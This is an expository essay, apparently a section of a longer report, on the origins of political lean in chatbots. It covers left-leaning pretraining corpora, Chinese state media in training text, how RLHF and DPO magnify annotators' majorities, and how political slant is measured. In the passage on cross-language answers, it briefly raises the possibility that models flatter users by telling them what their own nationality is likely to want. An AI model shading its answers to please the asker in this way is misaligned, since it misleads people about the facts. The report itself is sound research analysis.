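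The more serious weakness is that the corpora are so alike, which a larger sample of issues would not fix. The stances of the four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at between 0.93 and 0.997, and RefinedWeb and the Pile are the closest pair. Falcon2's stances correlate at 0.88 with those of its own training text, RefinedWeb, so their correlation with the Pile, which it never trained on, must be between 0.84 and 0.91. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that repeats its training text from one that leans left for some other reason. A social democrat's answers to the questionnaire would probably correlate well with the Pile too. A right-leaning corpus and a model that followed it would be much stronger evidence, but none of these corpora leans right.

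Only Pythia differed from its training text, and it did so on migration. It slightly favored limits on migration, although documents in the Pile slightly opposed them. This difference probably means little, because the documents were almost evenly split and Pythia's answers were erratic.

Language models labeled the documents, and a model with a political lean might mistake left-wing opinions for neutral ones. Ceron and colleagues checked for this with news articles that human experts had already rated. The models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and they often labeled the ones they missed as neutral. This kind of error would make the corpora look more balanced than they are. It is harder to know how often the models labeled neutral documents as political. Neutral articles made up about two-fifths of the test, but neutral documents make up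 more than nine-tenths of the corpora, so even a low rate of such errors could account for many of the documents labeled political. The error rate on news articles is also a poor guide to the rate on recipes and forum posts.

The researchers also counted documents by source. Of the pages they could trace to a news outlet with a known slant, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning outlets. This is consistent with the main finding but adds little to it, because their list of popular American outlets had 74 on the left and 20 on the right, which made 79% of the list left-leaning.

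Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect correlation would not show that the text caused the model's stance. Some of their results favor the rival explanations. Political documents are rarer in Olmo 3's post-training data than in pretraining text, but they are far more one-sided. Stances are significantly stronger in the SFT data than in the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues, including migration, and in the DPO data on three. A developer assembled those post-training data, and other language models wrote much of them. If those data moved the model to the left, the shift was either the developer's choice or a side effect.

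Ceron and colleagues answer that post-training can't have added much, because the correlation with the pretraining text rose only from 0.91 in the base model to 0.96 in the SFT model. This doesn't follow, because correlation measures whether the model's stances follow the same pattern across issues as those in the text, not how strong the stances are. If SFT had doubled the strength of the model's stance on every issue, the correlation would not have changed. Other comparisons of base and finished models test the question more directly.

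### Chinese state media in training text

Showing that training text causes a pattern in a chatbot's answers requires changing the text and seeing how the model changes. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in one of the six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models*, most of which are about China. They studied a lean towards governments rather than a lean to the left. This makes it easier to separate the effect of training text from the effects of developer values and regulation, because it is hard to see why OpenAI or Anthropic would want their models to flatter the Chinese Communist Party, and China's content rules are written for chatbots offered to the public there.

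The researchers first established that text from the Chinese state gets into training data. They had 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for their wording in CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences that a reader would generally suspect copying.

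About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter that blocked official sites would miss most of them. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, described "the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps, reposts, and ordinary webpages" in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026).

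The team's best-known figure is that state text is 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia. This somewhat understates how common Wikipedia text is, because the comparison counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, state text still had 12 times as many matches as Wikipedia.

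OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the researchers in the second study looked for traces of it in the models. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of state media and a similar number that were distinctive of other Chinese web pages, then gave five commercial models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the others, which suggests the models weren't completing them just because official slogans are easy to guess.

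The third study changed the text. It used Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model that had read very little Chinese. The researchers continued its pretraining with one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news that the government had scripted
- news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates that the government had not scripted
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, without the ones that matched state text

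Every version then received the same English instruction training, as did a comparison model with no extra pretraining. GPT-4o judged whether each version's answer or the comparison model's was more favorable to the Chinese government, using 144 Chinese-language prompts about China. If the extra pretraining had no effect, GPT-4o would pick each version's answer about half the time. It picked the answer from the version trained on 6,400 scripted documents almost 80% of the time.

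All three sets made the answers more favorable, so some of the effect came from training on Chinese text of any kind, but the scripted news had the largest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the comparison model answered yes, as did a model trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. A model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democratic country.

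This experiment is the best evidence for inherited patterns, because only the pretraining text differed between versions. No annotator preferred the pro-government answers and no rule required them. The experiment does exaggerate the effect of state text, because the documents used last in training influence a model most. The state text came at the end, whereas a commercial developer would normally mix it in with trillions of other words. The researchers got similar results from Llama 3.1, but they don't claim to know how closely either test resembles the training of ChatGPT or Claude.

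### The same question in two languages

Only companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can remove state media from their commercial models' training text and retrain them, so Waight and colleagues compared models' answers in different languages instead. A model answering in Chinese draws more heavily on its Chinese training text. If state media have influenced the model, its answers about Chinese politics should therefore be more favorable to the government in Chinese than in English.

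In the fourth study, they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, about what chance would produce. With a language model as the judge and a larger set of prompts, the figure for China was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company had the higher figure.

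Researchers tend to write tidier questions than the public does. The fifth study therefore repeated the test with about 950 questions that real people had asked about Xi or the party, mostly from WildChat. The answers were again friendlier in Chinese.

The sixth study looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Georgian, for example, is mostly spoken in Georgia, so Georgian media should supply much of a model's Georgian training text about the country's politics. The researchers asked each model about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favored its government. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in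 the national language were slightly more critical.

The gap between languages could have other explanations. Chinese people may write warmly about their government without being directed to. A model might also have learned in post-training to please the person asking, and a question in Chinese is a good clue to who that is. The 37-country study makes the first of these less likely as a full explanation, since national pride would have to rise consistently as press freedom fell. The pattern also disappeared in control questions about the United States and China, so the models were not simply more positive in certain languages. Flattery is harder to rule out, because it too would appear mainly in answers about the reader's own country. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive. Their case rests on the studies combined and relies heavily on the Llama 2 experiment.

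### Newer models

The commercial models in these studies were out of date by the time *Nature* published the work, so the team repeated several tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4. Every newer model still gave friendlier answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed the state phrases at much higher rates than the old ones, which Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, expected because larger models memorize more. Messing also reports a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries between press freedom and how much answers in the national language favor the government.

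The old and new figures are not strictly comparable. For the rerun, the team discarded any question that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original study judged refusals like other answers. According to *Cross-National Audit*, the team's page on the method, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. The rerun also used different judges. Still, the direction of the result stayed the same after two years of new models and post-training methods.

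Unlike the other models, DeepSeek V4 Pro praised China in both English and Chinese. Comparing a model's answers across languages would miss this kind of bias, so *Cross-Model Audit* also compared nine models within each language, and DeepSeek's was the most favorable to China in both. This is what one would expect if its developer had trained it to comply with China's content rules, though Pan and Xu point out that different training text could also contribute. The American models, whose answers were much more favorable to China in Chinese than in English, seem more likely to have picked up the political slant of their training text in each language.

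### Who chose the text?

The main objection to this is that developers select the training text, so if a corpus leans left, its developer built it that way. Waight and her colleagues concede part of the point in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, where they say that AI companies could have found and excluded the state material.

Different teams built the corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied, using different collections and filters, yet all of the corpora lean left, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. If developers' choices caused the lean, at least one team would probably have chosen differently. It is more likely that the English-language web leans left and that ordinary filtering doesn't remove the lean.

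Filtering affects the size of the political lean in training text. Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 differ significantly from the less heavily filtered Pile and RefinedWeb in how strongly they favor an open foreign policy and oppose free-market economics. The lean also changed between versions of the Allen Institute's own corpora. Ceron and colleagues counted about 2.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the main pretraining text of Olmo 2, and about 1.8 in that of Olmo 3. Nothing suggests that the institute meant to change the politics of its data, but selecting documents for other reasons can evidently change the ratio considerably.

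The reply also covers only developers who chose their text without a political aim. Musk announced such an aim in 2025, when he said that Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors" and that xAI would then retrain the model on the corrected version, The Decoder reported. If xAI did this and deleted the opinions that Musk calls errors, Grok would learn its new lean in pretraining, by predicting text like any other model. The lean would still be an imposed value, because the company would have written it into the text.

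Meta's case lies between the Allen Institute's and Musk's. Meta blamed the internet for Llama's lean, and said in the same announcement that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean at half the rate of Llama 3.3 on a set of contentious topics. It changed both its training text and its post-training between the two models and did not say which had made the difference. Whichever it was, the web's political lean did not halve in that time. The text may well explain why Llama leaned left to begin with, but how much of that lean reached users depended on Meta's choices.

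## The case that feedback adds a lean nobody chose

Vance may be right that chatbots acquire much of their lean after pretraining but wrong that anyone put it there deliberately. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that three models moved sharply to the left once their developers had turned them into assistants. A third view is that such shifts come from collecting feedback and training on it. A small preference can enter through the annotators, the reward model or the training itself and grow from one step to the next, even if nobody at the company wants the result.

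In February 2023, after complaints about political bias in ChatGPT, OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* described how annotators, whom the company called reviewers, rated sample answers and how the model generalized from their ratings. OpenAI compared this process to training a dog. It had instructed reviewers not to favor any political group, and it called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features".

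OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more specific that year. In remarks about GPT-4 collected by New Atlas, he said he was "most nervous about" the bias of the people who rate answers. OpenAI was still working out how to select them and check that they were representative. He did not want "all American elite university students giving you your labels". In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he also said that human feedback made a model more useful with "remarkably little data". If so, a fairly small group of raters can have a large effect.

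A company that had chosen a lean might also have called it a bug, so these statements can't show whether the lean was deliberate. The mathematics of preference training supports the case better, because it shows how a modest majority among annotators can become near-unanimity in a chatbot's answers.

### How training magnifies a majority

In RLHF, the training program looks for the model with the highest value of

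average reward − b × (distance from the starting model).

The starting model is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The developer sets b, the weight of the penalty. With a small b, training can move the model far from the starting model to increase reward.

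This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO. Ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/b), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out when we compare two answers, A and B:

P_after(A) / P_after(B) = P_before(A) / P_before(B) × e^((r_A − r_B)/b)

The natural logarithm of such a ratio is called the log-odds. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

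log-odds after = log-odds before + (r_A − r_B)/b.

The first term on the right is what the model already tended to say, and the second is what feedback adds.

Suppose reply A opposes limits on immigration, reply B supports them, and 60% of annotators prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply, its log-odds of giving A over B are 0. With b = 1, training raises them to 0.405, and the model gives A 60% of the time, matching the share of annotators who prefer it. With b = 0.1, training raises them to 4.05, and the model gives A about 98% of the time.

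A model that initially favors the other reply ends up giving reply A at nearly the same rate. If it gave reply A only 30% of the time, its log-odds were −0.85, and adding 4.05 raises the rate to about 96%. But if the annotators are evenly split, the reward gap is zero and the model stays at 30% whatever the value of b, so balanced feedback preserves an inherited pattern.

| Annotators who prefer A | Start at 50%, b = 1 | Start at 50%, b = 0.1 | Start at 30%, b = 1 | Start at 30%, b = 0.1 |
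|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 31% | 39% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 34% | 76% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 39% | 96% |

The Bradley-Terry model treats a 60–40 split as a sign that A is somewhat better than B, as if all the annotators were judging the same quality and some got it wrong. That is reasonable when they are comparing two explanations of photosynthesis. On immigration, the 40% have probably not made a mistake, but training still treats their view as the worse answer and nearly eliminates it. This can happen without anyone deciding to remove that view. The developer chose b, but probably to keep the answers fluent and to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

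An AI judge can make this worse, because it may choose A in every comparison even if it prefers A only slightly. The data then show a 100% preference for A, for which the formula gives an infinite reward gap.

The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the annotators' split exactly and that training continues until it reaches the best possible solution. Neither is true in practice, and developers often stop early on purpose. The result also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving b. The percentages in the table are therefore limits that real training approaches to varying degrees, rather than forecasts.

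### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same formula in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* to show that RLHF can misrepresent annotators' preferences even if the reward model is perfect. Without a penalty, if 51% of annotators prefer one answer, the model that earns the most reward gives that answer every time. Some penalty is therefore necessary, but the usual one ties the result to the starting model, which already favors some answers over others. The trained model matches the annotators only if b is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer.

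The researchers call the extreme case "preference collapse". If the starting model assigns an answer a probability of practically zero, no realistic reward can make the trained model produce it, however many annotators prefer it. The term doesn't apply to the 98% in the example above, which comes from a small b magnifying the annotators' majority.

Xiao and colleagues found that such extremes were common. They had Llama 2 7B and a smaller Meta model, OPT-1.3B, write pairs of answers to the same prompts. The starting models usually gave one answer in a pair a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward models' preferences were much more moderate. Length may partly explain this, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens and shrinks with each one. The extremes therefore apply to particular wordings, and a model could give one wording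 of an answer against immigration limits a very low probability but still often oppose them in other words.

Xiao and colleagues also designed a different penalty that rewards variety in the answers. It reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 29% to 41%, though the text became somewhat less fluent. Developers who know and care about the effect can therefore weaken it.

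### Errors in the reward model

A real reward model also adds its own errors. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of style: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that the original and the rewrite differed mainly in one feature, then compared reward models' choices with people's.

Jargon illustrates the problem. In a sample of the reward models' training data, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. That is close to an even split, and they may have chosen many of those answers for other reasons. Yet on the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time. Across all five features, people tended slightly to choose answers with less of the feature (an average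 correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model had learned to favor answers with more of it (0.36).

This is the clearest example of a preference that nobody chose, but it isn't political. For a political lean to arise in the same way, answers on one side would have to contain more of some feature that the reward model overvalues. For instance, replies in favor of immigration might be gentler in tone than replies against it. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

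Collecting more judgments doesn't necessarily remove a lean. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out as the number of annotators grows, but a tendency that most annotators share does not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesizes that even working conditions could produce such a tendency, if stress or distressing material changes what a whole workforce rewards, but it has no data for this yet. Similarly, adding more annotators who mostly vote the same way would measure their shared opinion more precisely without making the result more politically balanced.

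### Who the annotators are

Companies say little about whom they hire to rate answers. OpenAI said in 2023 that it was working to share demographic information about its reviewers because their backgrounds were a potential source of bias. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and changed the Model Spec where they disagreed with it. This gave some members of the public a say in the rules, but they are not the people who rate answers.

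Research on other datasets gives a rough idea of annotators' politics. Santy and colleagues, cited by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, found that datasets and models in language research disproportionately match the judgments of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. College-educated and younger Americans tend to lean Democratic, but white Americans as a whole do not, so this profile is not enough to predict how a given company's annotators vote. Many annotators also live outside the United States, as some of those who trained InstructGPT did.

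*BA-DPO* (2026) uses MultiPref, one of the few public preference datasets that identify individual annotators, to study how annotators' biases get into a model. Each comparison in MultiPref was judged by four of its 227 annotators. In one part of the study, the starting model signed its answers equally often with names from each of several groups, so any preference for one group after training had to come from the feedback. Every model tested picked up the annotators' bias from DPO in every setting. The study also presents a version of DPO that estimates each annotator's bias and removes most of it, but developers can use it only if they have records of who judged what.

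### Feedback from the left and from the right

Training the same model on feedback from different groups is a more direct way to test whether annotators' politics matter. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany who rated a model's answers to gender-related prompts. Conservatives rated the answers about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, but the two groups' ratings of toxicity, helpfulness and stereotyping did not differ significantly.

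The researchers then used DPO to train seven models on the ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, but were no different in toxicity. This is a change in tone, and the researchers did not measure positions on policy. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on majority votes did. An engineer's seemingly technical choice between these two methods may thus affect the model's behavior more than the annotators' politics do.

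*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) deals more directly with political opinion. It gives examples in which models trained on Republican annotators' labels for comments on LGBTQ+ news seem to reproduce those annotators' views on transgender people.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on policy questions, reported in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They made two copies of each of three models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B). One copy received feedback from a simulated audience that was 90% Democratic, and the other from one that was 90% Republican.

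The feedback came from Pew Research Center surveys, which record how supporters of each party answered hundreds of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote eight answers to each of 500 questions. Simulated Democrats preferred an answer with the option most popular among Democrats to one with the least popular option, and simulated Republicans did the same for their party. The researchers then trained both copies of the model with DPO, using b = 0.1, and tested them on 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely.

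On average over five runs, the two copies chose different answers on 40.9% of the new questions for Qwen, 20.6% for GPT-OSS and 12.1% for Mistral. Some of these differences could be random, because the researchers did not train two copies on the same feedback for comparison. But in all 15 runs, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats than the other copy's answers.

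Some of the effect also carried over to new subjects. The researchers left out all the questions on one subject, such as economic policy, and then tested the copies on it. Qwen still moved in the expected direction for each of the four subjects they left out. Mistral did so reliably only for economic policy and welfare, and GPT-OSS was inconsistent. Feedback on one set of issues can therefore shift answers on others that no annotator saw, which is one way a developer can miss a lean.

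The experiment was deliberately extreme. Its simulated Democrats all preferred their party's most popular answer, although real Democrats disagree with one another. The results also depended heavily on how intense the training was. With b still at 0.1, a gentler training schedule produced differences on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral, so a real training run can stop far short of the formula's limit.

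Mixing the two audiences removed most of the effect. In a single test with an even smaller Qwen model, the copies differed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience, and on 3.8% when both learned from the general population. The copies become alike but not neutral, since both still move towards whatever the general population prefers.

Törnberg and colleagues focus mainly on users, whose ratings companies may also train on. In an earlier experiment they cite, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If each company trained on its own users' feedback, small differences between chatbots could attract different users, whose feedback would widen those differences. In the researchers' computer simulation, whether four nearly identical models drifted far apart in this way depended on how much users cared about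 political fit and how strongly the models responded. Nobody has shown that this is happening to commercial chatbots, but if it were, Grok and Claude could end up with opposite leans that neither company had planned.

These experiments show that politically one-sided annotators can give a model a lean. The third view explains why most chatbots lean left only if real annotators, or the AI models that have replaced them, favor the left. Some evidence that they do comes from reward models.

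### Reward models trained only on facts

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models score one political side's opinions higher. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style and length. They scored the statements with three open reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave left-leaning statements a higher average score, and the difference grew with model size.

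Preference data reflect many kinds of judgment, so the researchers trained reward models on factual accuracy alone. They used four datasets: science questions, claims about Wikipedia entries, questions about common misconceptions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by AI. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on each dataset to score true statements above false ones. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model scored the left-leaning political statements higher.

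One possible cause was political content in the datasets. Fulay and colleagues found such content in about 2% of the misconceptions data and less than 1% of the rest. Before training, they removed what they found, but the lean still appeared.

The lean could also have come from style. If false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often, for example, a reward model could learn to penalize the word, and so give right-leaning statements lower scores. To check, the researchers trained a simple model that used only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the AI-written facts, so style may explain that result. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relation to the Pythia models' lean.

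The lean also varied by topic. Both the ordinary reward models and the ones trained on facts preferred right-leaning statements on taxes. Those trained on facts also preferred them on the death penalty. They leaned furthest left on labor unions, by more than three times as much as on climate change, according to the researchers' regression. This pattern is odd if the models lean left because the facts favor the left, since the scientific evidence is clearest on climate change.

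Fulay and colleagues left the cause of the lean open. Pretraining is a strong candidate, because a reward model keeps most of what it learned as a language model. The Pythia models all learned from the Pile, one of the corpora that Ceron and colleagues found to lean left. After the same training on facts, the larger models usually leaned further left, perhaps because they had learned more from that text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), a study of ten open reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 models, argues for this kind of explanation. A Pythia model produces no reward score before it is trained on facts, so Fulay and colleagues had no earlier score to compare. That training may have created the lean or only made it visible.

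A similar pattern appears as chatbots get larger. Exler, Schutera and colleagues found in *Large Means Left* (2025) that larger models agreed more with left-leaning German parties. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models moved towards the libertarian left in tests in 14 languages.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) found a different pattern when it compared seven open reward models, including two that Fulay and colleagues had tested, with Americans' answers to Pew surveys. The best match was with people from the South with less formal education, not the elite students Altman was worried about. The method may account for some of this. Yang turned the reward scores for each question into percentages and compared them with the percentage of each group that chose each answer. A reward model that gives all the options similar scores will therefore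 resemble whichever group is most divided, whatever that group's politics. Still, the two models used in both studies look left-leaning in Fulay and colleagues' test and unlike liberals in Yang's, so the lean in the first test may depend partly on the statements GPT-3.5 wrote for it.

### Is a lean that follows from accuracy a bias?

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that if training a model to be accurate moves it to the left, the shift is not a defect. Companies train their models to be honest and harmless. An honest model accepts the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. A harmless model avoids hateful or exclusionary statements, which he thinks requires moral assumptions that liberals hold more strongly. He concludes that a model that succeeds at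 both will lean left, and that people who want to remove the lean are asking for a less honest or more harmful model.

The researchers he criticizes worry about the effect on users. If hundreds of millions of people consult chatbots that favor the same side, elections and public debate could suffer, whether the lean began with an error or with a sincere attempt to be truthful. On this view, a company has a duty to be impartial as well as accurate, and aiming for honesty does not excuse a failure to represent people's opinions fairly.

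Hagendorff's case is strong on questions of fact. Answering that human activity is warming the climate is not bias, even if one party dislikes the answer, and giving equal weight to a false claim would mislead people. But most political disputes also depend on what people value. Facts alone can't establish how strong labor unions should be, yet the reward models trained on facts leaned furthest left on that topic, and honesty can't justify that part of the lean.

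His point about harmlessness concerns a choice of values, as he partly concedes. He notes that a conservative might want a model to respect loyalty, authority and tradition, and that companies had left these out of their instructions. Anthropic has since published a trait about respecting traditional values and institutions, so a company can include such values without giving up honesty. If a company leaves them out because nobody on the team thought of them, the resulting lean is a side effect, but it looks more like an imposed value if the company considered them and decided against them.

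The immigration question involves disputes about both facts and values. A chatbot that accurately reports how often immigrants commit crimes may please one side more than the other, and the company has no reason to apologize for that. If the chatbot then concludes that the country should admit more immigrants, it has added a judgment about how to weigh migrants' interests against residents' interests, which training on facts could not have settled.

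## What tests of political lean measure

The three views disagree about where the lean comes from, but each assumes a lean of a certain size. If chatbots took the left's side in nine political answers out of ten, something would have to be magnifying the mild imbalance that Ceron and colleagues found in pretraining text. If they did so only when a questionnaire ruled out a balanced answer, companies could hardly be putting their worldview into "every chat", as Vance says. We therefore need to know the size of the lean before we can settle its origin, and the measured size depends heavily on the test.

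Two results from the 2026 midterms show that a test's result can depend heavily on whether the chatbot is told to choose. When Convovo told OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name a candidate, the model chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers. In the last days before the vote, researchers at Princeton sent election questions through the ChatGPT accounts of 160 Americans. Of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice, 2 contained an outright recommendation, according to the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

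### Forced choices

A forced-choice test makes the model agree, disagree or pick an option, with no room for a balanced answer. The best-known example is the Political Compass, which put every model in *The Hidden Bias* on the libertarian left. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger and colleagues (2024) found that models gave different answers when they weren't forced to choose. The answers also depended on how the models were forced and how the statements were phrased, and changed again when the models could reply at length. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) takes this as a sign that models adapt to the context of an exchange as well as to the question.

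The questionnaire result is easy to repeat. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter. But a model's position on a questionnaire is a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. Barmettler (2026), whom Timoneda cites, also had models vote in 48 real Swiss referendums. Most voted like moderates, although their questionnaire answers leaned left. Referendums also force a choice, so the forced-choice format can't fully explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that a referendum is about a particular law, while questionnaires tend to use sweeping statements.

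Forced-choice tests are better at detecting change, because whatever distorts the first result will probably distort the second in the same way. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes given to seven chatbots. Only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. A model that refuses to choose may still have a preference, and Tam has looked for hidden preferences in a model's internals.

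### Short answers to open questions

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford University let readers decide what counts as slanted. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. Americans then compared the anonymous answers in pairs. They made 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, or about 18 each, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

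Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Readers saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that in Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. Their average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

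An answer could seem slanted because of what it left out. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba generated an answer that called for ending the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers placed it on the left.

The researchers also found that an instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans. Much of what they measured was therefore a default that a user or a company could change with a sentence. They told Fox Business that they were studying how users perceive models, not the motives of AI companies (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*). Their result is compatible with all three origins.

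In June 2026 the Washington Post put questions from this study to six newer models and limited each answer to 30 words. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, explains that a reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

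| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab, a right-wing social network) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

In one case, GPT-5.5 gave only the right's side. Claude presented both sides in 57% of its answers, and Gemini in 93%. Chance is unlikely to explain these results, because the Post asked every question five times and the shares stayed fairly stable.

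Thirty words leave room for either one argument with a reason or two arguments without reasons, so a model has to leave something out. GPT-5.5 usually left out the case for the right, though Gemini's answers show that a model could avoid this within the limit. Still, the Post ran the models through the API with its own instructions, so they lacked the system prompts of the consumer products. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that Claude generally has more space for context.

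Presenting both sides does not always improve an answer. Gemini was the only chatbot to offer an argument in favor when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and the Post's method counts that as balance. The Decoder objects that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model could score as neutral by treating a settled matter as open.

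DeepSeek looked neutral in the first study but gave left-only answers 70% of the time in the second, although both studies drew on the same set of questions. The company had released new models in between. The Post also asked for shorter answers than Westwood and his colleagues had, and it counted positions, whereas they had asked for impressions. Any of these differences could have caused the change in results.

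### Writing tasks

People also use chatbots to write essays, speeches and posts, where a lean could reach readers who never asked a chatbot anything. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested for a lean in this kind of writing before Sweden's election in September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from popular Swedish voter guides, with 77 writing tasks based on real users' requests. Each combination had three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. That made 24,717 prompts for each of six models, or 148,302 in all.

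Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five classes from entirely in favor to entirely against, with refusals kept apart. The researchers scored the classes from +2 to −2 and averaged them for each proposal. When the neutral prompts raised a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts entirely in favor, 1 mostly in favor, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. Its score is

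(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46.

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok also differed from them on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants (+1.22, against −0.03 for the others) and on deporting people with dual citizenship (+1.55 against +0.68). Most of the texts from OpenAI's model were balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals, far more proposals than for any other model.

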